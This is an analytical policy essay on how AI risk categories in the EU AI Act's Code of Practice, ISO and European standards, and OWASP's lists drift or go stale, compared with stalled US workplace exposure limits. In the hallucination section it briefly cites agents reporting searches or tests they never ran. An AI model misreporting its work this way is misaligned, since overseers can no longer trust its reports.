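Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, responded to the first draft in *EU AI Act* (2024), where the company's Yacine Jernite criticised the draft's choice of risks. Jernite considered CBRN risks remote on the evidence then available and called loss of control a speculative notion with no clear definition. Jernite also argued that persuasion depended too much on context for a developer to measure it in the model alone, and that automated AI research was at best a factor in other risks rather than a risk itself. In Jernite's view, only cyber offence and large-scale discrimination had more specific accounts of harm behind them, and even those were hard to link to anything measurable in a model.

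In Jernite's view, the list left out the most likely source of large-scale harm, which is companies deploying immature products in important settings. One example was faulty AI-written code that causes a worldwide outage like the one involving the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. Another was a model that summarises people's histories for officials who decide on unemployment benefits. In both cases the model does ordinary work badly, without a malicious user or a loss of control.

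Jernite also argued that the drafters started with these few dangers because the largest developers, whose agreement they needed, had already written safety frameworks about them. Small developers would then pay for tests that only large ones had designed. Hugging Face has an interest here, since many of its users are small developers, but the drafters later gave some support to the factual part of the claim. According to the 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from civil society groups, the drafters defended the third draft partly because it resembled frameworks "many companies are already using".

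The drafters answered the objection about evidence with the precautionary principle. In the second draft, they wrote that the principle matters most where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and that signatories should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption. This is a good reason to include a severe risk, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, before it has harmed anyone. Jernite was also judging the models of 2024, and later models have made several of these dangers much less remote. But precaution is no reason to leave out harms that are already well documented. Jernite's complaint on that point grew stronger when the drafters removed discrimination, one of the two risks with better evidence.

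Hugging Face objected again in its comments on the third draft, published in a second post titled *EU AI Act*. But it welcomed an appendix that prepared for regular updates, because companies could then focus on present risks instead of predicting the technology years ahead.

### Whether discrimination belongs on the mandatory list

Civil society groups had objected to the Code's treatment of discrimination from the beginning. CDT (2024) complained that the first draft covered it last and too narrowly. When the Code dropped discrimination from its mandatory list, groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society warned in a letter that companies would now select their risks instead of investigating them. They also cited a separate letter of concern from members of the European Parliament and a representative of the Spanish presidency, who had negotiated the Act.

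The drafters had several reasons for the change. They regarded the optional risks as serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", as quoted in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). They thought these risks appear more clearly in finished systems than in models. They also read the Act's definition as covering only risks from high-impact capabilities.

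The wording of Article 3(65) supports that reading. In their statement on the final text, the chairs called this link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition. There is also a practical argument for the reading. If a 2022 model discriminates against job applicants as badly as the newest one does, a duty on 5 to 15 companies will miss most of the problem, and a rule for everyone who sells hiring software will do more good.

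The critics pointed out that Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights and that recital 110 names harmful bias and discrimination. CDT added that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces a passage that partly supports this, since it allows a model to count as posing systemic risk because of its reach. But the passage concerns which models the rules cover, and the dispute is about which risks their developers must assess. On the wording alone, the drafters have the better case, because the definition in Article 3(65) uses reach and fundamental rights to describe a risk's impact and still requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

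The wording did not force the drafters to remove discrimination, though, because they had used the same criterion in the second draft and kept discrimination on the mandatory list. CDT also cited research which found that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understand the dialect better. Findings about one dialect can't show that discrimination in general gets worse with scale, but they make it hard to exclude the whole category as unrelated to advanced capabilities.

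The argument that other laws will deal with the problem is weaker. Suppose a large developer's model rates texts in a certain dialect as less intelligent, and two smaller companies build on it. One sells a program that ranks job applicants. This is a high-risk system, so the company must examine its own data for bias and manage risks to fundamental rights. But CDT notes that Article 9 covers only risks the company can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information, and the company cannot retrain the developer's model. The other company sells a writing assistant for schoolwork that falls outside the high-risk areas, so it has no such duties.

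The other EU laws on the drafters' list help only in some cases. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model developers run neither. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. Equality law prohibits employers from discriminating, but it helps rejected applicants only if they suspect discrimination, whereas a duty on the model's developer would apply before release. The drafters also rely on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, whose supporting standards are late.

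The final text is a compromise that improves on the third draft from the critics' point of view. Non-discrimination is now among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their list, so a company can't simply ignore it. The company can still decide that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and stop considering it. Signatories publish summaries of their reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outsiders may never learn which companies considered discrimination and set it aside.

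## How ISO and European standards turn categories into requirements

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is too vague for an engineer to test. EU product law has left such details to technical standards since 1985, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. The standards are therefore worth examining closely for a frozen list of failures.

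A standard can name specific failures and prescribe a test or remedy for each, or it can require a company to run a process for finding and controlling failures of any kind. The second type is often called a management standard, and the main AI standards so far are mostly of this type.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through a committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, which appoint experts to do the drafting. A document starts as a proposal, then goes through a working draft, a committee draft, a draft international standard and a final draft.

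Under the procedures in ISO/IEC (2026), a national body can join a committee as a participating member or an observer. Participating members have to vote on every formal question, and observers may comment and attend meetings. All national bodies, including those outside the committee, may vote on the last two drafts. A participating member that persistently fails to vote or take part becomes an observer. Each body is supposed to take account of all relevant interests in its own country. After publication, the members periodically review the document and decide whether to keep, change or withdraw it.

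A researcher can name a new failure mode quickly, but experts must agree on the wording and national bodies must vote on it before the name can enter an ISO standard. Established terms are therefore more likely to be included. ISO and IEC also publish less formal documents, including technical reports, which only provide information, and technical specifications, which cover subjects that are still developing.

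### Bias came early and hallucination late

ISO and IEC addressed bias first in a technical report, TR 24027 (2021), and then in their general AI vocabulary, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022). The vocabulary defines bias as a systematic difference in how certain objects, people or groups are treated compared with others. By that definition, a hospital program that prioritizes heart attacks over sprained ankles is biased. ISO and IEC therefore use "unwanted bias" to mean a failure, which still requires someone to decide which biases are unwanted.

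The technical specification TS 12791 (2024) describes ways to treat unwanted bias, but only in machine learning that sorts cases into classes or predicts a number. It suits a program that scores loan applications, but it was not written for a chatbot that writes warmer job references for men than for women, which most people would also call bias.

Bias is much less prominent in the two broader standards from 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system. Both mention fairness as one of several objectives an organisation may want to consider, and neither sets a permitted level of bias. In *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, Leone de Castris compared these two standards with NIST's framework and a Chinese one and drew up a common list of hazards. The list includes "inaccurate outputs" and "discriminatory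 and harmful outputs", which would cover hallucination and toxicity without using either word.

Hallucination first appeared in the vocabulary in a draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025). National bodies voted on the draft between 25 August and 17 November 2025, more than three years after the first edition. A catalogue summary of the draft lists hallucination as a risk and describes it as producing content "not directly grounded in source data" (ISO/IEC, 2025). If the final text keeps that meaning, ISO's definition of hallucination will include true but unsupported statements, which NIST's short definition of confabulation leaves out.

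The European version of the amendment is planned for publication in March 2027 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2025). Work on a second amendment began in October 2025, before the vote on the first had closed (DIN, *Information technology*). ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022) offers the vocabulary for use in developing other standards, so a narrow or dated definition can spread to texts that impose duties, even though the vocabulary itself imposes none.

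### Risk to the company and risk to other people

The European Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Adopting the standard could have saved time, but the Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because "risk" has different meanings in the standard and the Act.

As Leone de Castris explains, ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be good or bad. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm includes interference with fundamental rights. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects applicants over fifty, who never learn why. The employer still fills its posts, and the software company keeps a satisfied customer. The risk looks small under the ISO definition unless a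 lawsuit or a newspaper story is likely, but it is serious from the start under the Act's definition. Two standards that both mention bias can therefore lead a company to very different priorities.

### Who writes the European standards

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on ten aspects of AI systems. According to The European Files, five of these concern the system's accuracy, robustness, security, transparency and human oversight. The other five concern how providers manage risks, handle data, keep records, control quality and show that they conform. Several of the ten are opposites of failure modes, but none is a failure mode itself.

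About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Sources disagree about whom the members represent. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 9 per cent of the members as civil society (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half.

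Both figures could be right, because the Commission's combines four groups. Outsiders can't easily check either figure, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, and under its code of conduct participants are not supposed to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. The Commission argues that a large role for industry is reasonable, since companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. It also points out that an organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on risk management. Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work but don't vote or write the text.

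This secrecy makes it harder for critics to challenge a list. When the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice dropped discrimination from the mandatory risks, civil society groups could compare the published drafts and object. JTC 21 keeps its minutes and working documents closed, so if its experts delete a hazard early on, the public sees only the version that goes out for comment, and usually has to buy it. Germany's standards body charges at least €173.40 for the draft on risk management, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

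In its defence, the Commission argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect. The Court of Justice has ruled that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing finished harmonised standards, but the European Ombudsman noted that the Court took no position on the documents behind them. The Commission's argument is legally coherent, but experts choose what goes into a standard before it has legal effect. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

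### Missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the AI Act's harmonised standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes the standards as "long-overdue".

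EU legislators responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the Act that postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules will apply from 2 August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had only given itself more time.

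The extra time may not be enough. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that JTC 21 finished a draft of its risk management standard, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope. According to Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), a 12-week ballot opened on 7 May 2026, about fifteen months later than planned. In Germany, the public could still comment until 11 November. The planned publication date is 30 March 2027, which would leave companies eight months before the first deadline. The Commission also has to assess the text within that time and, if satisfied, cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

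If the standards are late again, the Commission can issue guidance. It can also write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act, though it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models.

The delay has had one accidental benefit. If JTC 21 had met its first deadline, it would have finished the text before most of today's AI agents existed, and companies might now be building their compliance around that text.

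### What the draft risk standard requires

The draft of May 2026, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, is 71 pages long, and none of its clause headings mentions hallucination, bias or toxicity. It sets out a procedure instead. Take a company that sells a program which summarises job applications and ranks the applicants. The company would have to work through roughly these steps:

1. Describe the program's intended purpose and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as recruiters who read only the summaries.
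2. Identify hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and the situations in which people would be exposed to them. One hazard is that the model leaves out a qualification or invents one.
3. Estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be, and compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk.
4. Test the program, reduce the risks and judge whether those that remain are acceptable.
5. Collect information after release, review it and act on it.

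The company has to deal with invented qualifications even if nobody there knows the term "hallucination". The definitions are also broad enough to cover many newer failures. Foreseeable misuse includes use that results from interaction with other AI systems, so a company might have to consider an agent that feeds false information into its program. Interference with a fundamental right counts as harm even if the person suffers no loss. The draft's example is reading someone's private information without consent.

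The draft requires the provider to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but gives no acceptable levels, so the provider sets the limits. One company might tolerate an invented qualification in one summary out of a thousand and a competitor in one out of fifty, and both could claim to conform if they could support their figures with evidence. The draft does constrain providers a little, because it defines acceptable risk by reference to the current values of society and discusses limits on fundamental rights in an annex.

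Annex A gives about five pages of example hazards with related scenarios and harms. JTC 21 has labelled this annex "informative", so it adds no requirements. A provider that checked its product only against the examples would not have followed the standard, which requires it to identify the hazards of its own system.

Once the Commission cites the final standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to conform. A company could not gain that presumption by checking only a list of failures, because prEN 18228 requires it to look for unlisted ones too. If it searches competently and still misses a failure, it may keep the presumption, since a process standard cannot guarantee that the required search will find every failure.

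A provider might also use the definition of "state of the art" to argue against testing for a new kind of failure. It has to take the state of the art into account when deciding whether a system is fit for sale. The draft defines this as generally accepted good practice, and notes that it does not necessarily include the latest research still at an experimental stage. If the only known test came from a recent paper, the provider could say that good practice did not yet require it.

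### Where a fixed list could still come from

ISO/IEC 42001, prEN 18228 and EN 18286, the one European standard already published, all prescribe a process. The claim that these standards freeze a list of failures is therefore mostly wrong about the most important texts. The draft of EN 18286, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers topics such as staff responsibilities, suppliers, changes to a system and the reporting of serious incidents.

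More specific documents are coming, though. A list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official website on quality and standards, includes a planned technical report called "Check List for AI Risks Management". The report would not be binding, but an auditor with two days for a company would find a checklist much easier to use than an open-ended search. There is a good case for a checklist. Leone de Castris argues that a shared list of common risks helps organisations find at least some of the risks they face, and JTC 21 could update a separate report without reopening the standard. The same Luxembourg list includes a draft on bias, prEN 18283, and one on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision. Fixed tests and measures are more likely to appear in documents like these than in the general standard on risk.

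References between documents can also become outdated. The draft of prEN 18228 follows the usual rule that a dated reference applies only to that edition, while an undated one applies to the latest. It contains a dated reference, with the year still to be filled in, to a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, but the Luxembourg list has three separate documents on these subjects. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 refers to Annex F of prEN 18228 for information on fundamental rights, but the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228 has no Annex F. Editors can easily correct such slips before publication, but afterwards even a small correction may need another formal procedure.

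The strongest pressure for fixed tests may come from the European Commission, which told the Ombudsman that it will review the standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. Yet prEN 18228 has a clause on staff competence and lets each provider set its own criteria for acceptable risk. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of its main concerns was how detailed the technical requirements were. If it applies the checklist strictly, JTC 21 will have to replace some of the provider's judgement with named tests and numbers. Companies would know more clearly what was required of them, but the standard would contain the kind of detail that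 goes out of date fastest.

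## How a written category goes out of date

An official list of failures can go out of date in three ways. People may start using a category's name to mean something else. The indicator used for a category may stop measuring what it once measured. Or the list may omit failures that researchers have found since it was written, even if its existing categories are still sound. Editors need to know which has happened, because the first problem calls for a better definition, the second for a better indicator, and the third for new entries.

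### "Hallucination" changes its meaning

Before models worked as agents, the meaning of "hallucination" had already widened from unfaithful summaries to false answers from memory. Now the word can also describe an agent's reports of things that never happened, such as the results of a database search it didn't run. A tester can catch an unfaithful summary by comparing it with the source document and a false answer by checking a reference work, but can catch an invented search only by checking the log of what the agent did.

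A list that security engineers use has changed in a similar way. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes ranked lists of the ten biggest security risks for various kinds of software. Its first list for applications built on large language models covered false output under "Overreliance", meaning that people or systems depend on a model without checking it (OWASP, 2023). The next edition had an entry called "Misinformation", which was still mostly about users who trust fluent text too much, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the changes by the security company Invicti.

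The 2026 entry on misinformation is broader. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes misinformation as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Hallucination is one of several causes, along with ambiguous prompts and biased data. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files a critical ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. A company that tested only whether its users believe a chatbot too readily would not have caught this.

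Whether an output counts as a failure therefore depends on which text a company follows:

| Output | Unsupported by a source (summarisation research, ISO/IEC's draft) | False but confident (NIST's short definition) | Misinformation (OWASP's 2026 list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary correctly adds a date missing from the article | Yes | No | Arguably, because the date is unsupported |
| A chatbot confidently gives the wrong year for a treaty | Only if world knowledge counts as the source | Yes | Yes, if somebody might rely on it |
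| An agent reports the results of a test it never ran | Yes, if its activity log counts as the source | Yes | Yes, if a person or system might act on them |

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, defines hallucination differently. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guesses, out of those it fails to answer correctly. Declining to answer doesn't count as hallucination. The firm reported a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late October 2026 and 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November.

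These figures show how often a model gave a wrong answer among the questions it failed to answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that were false. Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions. One answers 900 correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 of the other 100, so its rate is 59 per cent. The other answers 400 correctly and guesses wrongly on 60 of the other 600, so its rate is 10 per cent, although it has given almost the same number of false answers. The rate is a good measure of whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but a law that capped "hallucination" without specifying which measure to use could favour either model.

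The wide spread is also evidence that the category is still useful. With rates from 4 to 59 per cent, a hospital choosing a model has good reason to compare the rates. If every leading model scored close to zero, officials could reasonably ask whether they still needed the category. The term does need a more exact definition.

### Toxicity scores change when the text does not

An indicator can go out of date even if its name and threshold stay the same. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective API to rescore the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which had received their published scores from the same API before September 2020. When the same prompts were rescored in February 2023, the number above the 0.5 toxicity cut-off fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 per cent (the paper's text gives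 49). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

Jigsaw had retrained the classifier in the meantime. Retraining was reasonable because slurs and coded insults change, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw offered no fixed versions or change log. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group and said it could not announce them all.

The retraining also changed how models ranked. HELM, the suite of model tests that had adopted Perspective, was about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of its 37 models. HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of outputs that the classifier labels toxic. On that measure, 13 models got a different result and 24 changed rank, some only because others had moved past them. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd as its share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. The least toxic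 models mostly kept their places.

A fall of that size could decide whether a company complied with a legal limit. If the law capped toxic output at 1 per cent and a model's toxic share was 1.1 per cent, a 16 per cent drop would bring it to about 0.92 per cent. The model would become legal because a supplier had updated its software, and an update that raised the share could put a legal model over the limit.

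Updating only half of a test causes a subtler error. HELM and many researchers sorted prompts into toxic and non-toxic by their 2020 scores, but scored the models' continuations with whatever version of Perspective was current. Many prompts in the toxic group would no longer have qualified for it, and milder prompts tend to lead to milder continuations. When Pozzobon's team rescored both prompts and continuations, the models looked more toxic than under the mixed method. Comparisons between papers had a similar problem. The paper introducing UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, had come out only a few months earlier but took its results for rival methods from an older paper. Rescoring cut UDDIA's worst-case toxicity from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent, yet made it look worse relative to its rivals, because their scores fell too.

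Perspective also suited short comments better than long answers. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation left out. This hardly mattered for a sentence completed by GPT-2, but toxic text in the last five-sixths of a 3,000-character chatbot answer would not affect the score.

Version numbers would solve part of the problem. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that suites such as HELM keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model, to reveal any change in the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues point to a testing tool from the research group EleutherAI, whose maintainers give a task a new version number whenever a change makes its results no longer comparable with earlier ones. But if a regulator fixes one version to keep results comparable, that version won't recognize slurs that appear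 later. The regulator would need the old version to compare results over time and a newer one to decide what is toxic now.

Nobody will have that choice with Perspective after 31 December 2026. In its notice on Perspective API, Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service and explains that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to check new tools against those scores but not score new text.

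None of the replacements examined has both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own data and so inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, but the company can change the model behind them. Newer "guard" models apply whatever definition the user writes into the prompt, so two companies could use the same model and measure different things. A regulator whose rule relied on Perspective would have to choose a new definition of toxicity along with a new supplier.

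### Lists gain and lose entries

Lists with frequent editions give a better idea than laws and formal standards of how quickly a list of failures would change if its editors were free to revise it. Laws and formal standards change too rarely to show this. OWASP has published three editions of its list for language model applications: the first in 2023, one for 2025 announced in November 2024 (OWASP, 2024), and one published in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

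Between the first two editions of OWASP's list, eight of the ten entries survived in some form, though only three kept the same name. "Insecure Plugin Design" and "Model Theft" disappeared as separate entries. According to Pillar Security's *Strengthening LLM Security*, parts of the plugin entry moved into "Excessive Agency", which covers systems with too many functions, permissions or freedoms, and concerns about model theft moved into "Unbounded Consumption", which had replaced denial of service. OWASP also added an entry on leaks of the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application gives its model, and another on weaknesses in the databases from which models retrieve information.

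The 2026 edition kept all ten categories, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, but put eight of them in a different order and renamed one. Counting a merged entry as dropped, the changes look like this:

| List | Continued | Merged into other entries | Added | Share of new list that is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2023 to 2025 edition | 8 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| OWASP, 2025 to 2026 edition | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
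| AI Risk Repository subdomains, December 2024 to 2026 | 23 | 0 | 1 | 4% |

The OWASP counts involve some judgement. If "Misinformation" is a new entry and not a successor to "Overreliance", the first figure rises to 30 per cent. The limit of ten entries also affects the counts, because an entry can drop out when voters consider something else more urgent, even if attackers are still exploiting it. OWASP's contributors had written up 43 threats before voting on the first list.

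Entries named after a component have been the least stable. OWASP dropped its plugin entry after one edition. "System Prompt Leakage" also lasted one edition before OWASP widened it to "Hidden Context Exposure", which also covers retrieved documents and descriptions of the model's tools. "Sensitive Information Disclosure", which names a harm, has kept its name in all three editions. Ten entries are too few to prove a rule, and model theft is a counterexample. Still, legislators would do well to name categories after harms rather than components.

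The zero for 2026 is misleading in another way. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate top ten for agentic applications. It then split the subject between the two lists, one for models as software components and one for models that act. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a bulletin of 9 November, describes a similar split in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The taxonomy had editions dated 2023 and 2025, and the new draft, open for public comment until 18 December, has a separate index of attacks on agentic systems alongside the general one.

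A second list lets editors add a whole subject quickly without changing the first list for the people who use it. But a contract that requires a supplier to follow "the latest edition" of OWASP's list for language model applications would bind the supplier to the August 2026 text and not to the agent list, because that is a different document. NIST's index also covers only attacks, so an agent that exceeds its instructions without an attacker falls outside it however often NIST revises it.

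The categories in the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT and elsewhere compile from other people's taxonomies, have been much more stable. The repository grew from about 770 risks from 43 frameworks in August 2024 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025) to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by March 2026 (*The AI risk repository*). Yet the compilers have since added only one subdomain to the 23 they had in 2024 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Updates*, 2024). It covers risks from interactions between AI systems, such as collusion or failures that spread from one system to another.

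This is weaker evidence for lasting categories than it seems. The compilers put each risk into the most suitable existing subdomain, and many of the frameworks they added were not new. The December 2024 batch, for example, included one from 2018. Much of the growth probably came from familiar risks described in different words. *The AI risk repository* also found that the average framework mentioned only 8 of the 24 subdomains and the most thorough mentioned 19, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on a single list. Some of the risks missing from an old list may have been missing when it was published.

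Editors also have trouble telling when to retire an entry. For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared its contributors' votes with 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and gave the votes three-quarters of the weight. Prompt injection (an attack through crafted input) would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP kept it in first place, arguing that companies defend against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach public databases. This argument is plausible, but editors could use it to keep almost any entry with few incidents.

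Misinformation had the opposite result, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. Invicti concludes that many security teams still judge the risk by how people used models in the past. Part of the gap may instead come from the wider definition, which covers more incidents. Either way, the drop in expert interest did not show that the failure had become rare.

### How many entries a list lacks

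A simple model shows how these delays add up. Suppose researchers identify *r* new failure modes a year. Drafters stop adding entries *L* years before publication, and editions appear *T* years apart. On publication day the list already lacks *rL* failure modes. After another *t* years it lacks *r*(*L* + *t*), until the next edition brings the number back down to *rL*. Since *t* runs evenly from 0 to *T*, its average is *T*/2, and the average number missing is:

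*r*(*L* + *T*/2)

The figures below assume two new failure modes a year. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Drafting delay *L* | Time between editions *T* | Missing at publication | Missing on average | Missing just before the next edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5 years | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 3 years | 1 year | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 5 years | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 6 months | 1 year | 1 | 2 | 3 |

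Cutting a year from the drafting delay does twice as much to keep a list current as cutting a year from the time between editions. A list with a six-month delay that stays in force for five years is slightly more current on average than an annual list with a three-year delay. Officials who promise frequent reviews but keep a slow approval process will therefore gain less than they expect. Updates can also be less frequent than planned. The AI Risk Repository was scheduled for quarterly updates in 2025 but received only two.

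The rate *r* is the hardest input to estimate. OWASP added two entries to its main list between October 2023 and August 2026, or about 0.7 a year. Counting the ten entries on its agent list as well gives about four a year, which is too high because the two lists overlap. New failures tend to appear in groups when people start using a technology differently, so a list published just before agents became common would fall behind much faster than it would at the average rate.

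The model also gives every missing entry equal weight and starts from a complete list, which few drafters have. Its most serious omission is the possibility that an old entry may be broad enough to cover a new failure. If existing entries cover a share *a* of new failure modes, the average number missing falls to *r*(1 − *a*)(*L* + *T*/2). With *a* at 80 per cent, the slow list in the top row lacks 2.2 entries on average instead of 11, almost as few as the fast list in the bottom row.

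Broad wording could therefore work nearly as well as fast revision, and a legislature would need to adopt it only once. But when a broad entry takes in new failures, what it covers in practice changes, so earlier tests may miss them. A company that tested its chatbot for misinformation in 2025 could truthfully say in late 2026 that it had covered an item still on OWASP's list, even if it had never checked what its agents do with a false answer.

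## Lists of toxic substances that the law did not update

OWASP's contributors can replace their whole list of security risks in one edition. Officials who want to change a list in a law or regulation may have to justify each change separately, and they can fall decades behind. This happened in the United States with two lists of toxic substances, one for workplace air and one for air pollution.

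### Workplace limits from 1971

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) two years to adopt existing standards without public hearings or comment. In 1971, OSHA adopted about 425 permissible exposure limits this way. Each limit sets the highest concentration of a substance that workers may breathe, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift.

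About 400 of the limits came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association, according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014). The Labor Department had already copied that list into its rules for government contractors, and OSHA copied the rules. ACGIH updates its list every year and considers only health, not cost or feasibility. OSHA notes on its website that ACGIH does not intend its values as legal standards.

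Congress expected OSHA's limits to be "constantly improved and replaced as new knowledge and techniques are developed". But the shortcut soon expired, and to change a limit OSHA now has to publish a proposal, take comments and hold a hearing if anyone asks for one. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected OSHA's attempt to cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million to 1, and ruled that OSHA must first show that workers face a significant risk under the existing limit. OSHA must also show that industry can meet the new limit, both technically and economically.

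By 1988 OSHA had issued 24 standards for individual substances, or about 1.4 a year. At that pace it would have needed about 300 years to deal with the 428 substances it wanted to review.

### One rule for 428 substances

In January 1989 OSHA tried to deal with all 428 substances in one rule, using ACGIH's latest list to choose them. It lowered 212 limits, set 164 new ones, left 51 unchanged and raised one. The one it raised was evidently for carbon dioxide, which went from 5,000 to 10,000 ppm, so the old limits were not always too lax. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

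Both industry and unions sued. Industry groups complained that OSHA had put too many substances into one rule and allowed too little time for comment. The unions thought several limits were too weak and objected to giving employers four years to install equipment that was already on the market. In July 1992, in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule, although the parties had challenged only 23 of the 428 limits.

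In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (Justia), the judges accepted that OSHA could combine substances in one rule, but they said each limit needed its own evidence and explanation and found that many had neither. OSHA appeared to base the limit for bismuth telluride on one study, which had found almost no effects in animals at several times that concentration. It cited no studies for aluminium welding fumes. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, it compared dry cleaners' costs with the sales and profits of the whole personal-services sector, including barbers and funeral homes, which made the burden on dry cleaners look much smaller than it was.

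These faults were real, but the ruling restored the 1971 limits, for which OSHA had never had to make such findings. The judges accepted that a single rule might have been the only practical way to revise the limits. If so, they wrote, OSHA needed Congress to change the law.

OSHA resumed enforcing the old limits in March 1993. *Compliance and Enforcement Activities Affected by the PELs Decision* (Clark, 1993) includes a sample letter for OSHA's offices to send to employers who met the old limit but not the 1989 one. In the letter, OSHA called its own legal limit "insufficiently protective". Twelve states and territories planned to keep enforcing the 1989 limits under their own laws.

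OSHA tried again in 1995 with 60 substances, which it narrowed to 20 and then to seven. It dropped the project after several years of research, partly because exposure to some of the substances had already fallen and companies had voluntarily introduced controls, and partly because a full analysis of others would have cost too much.

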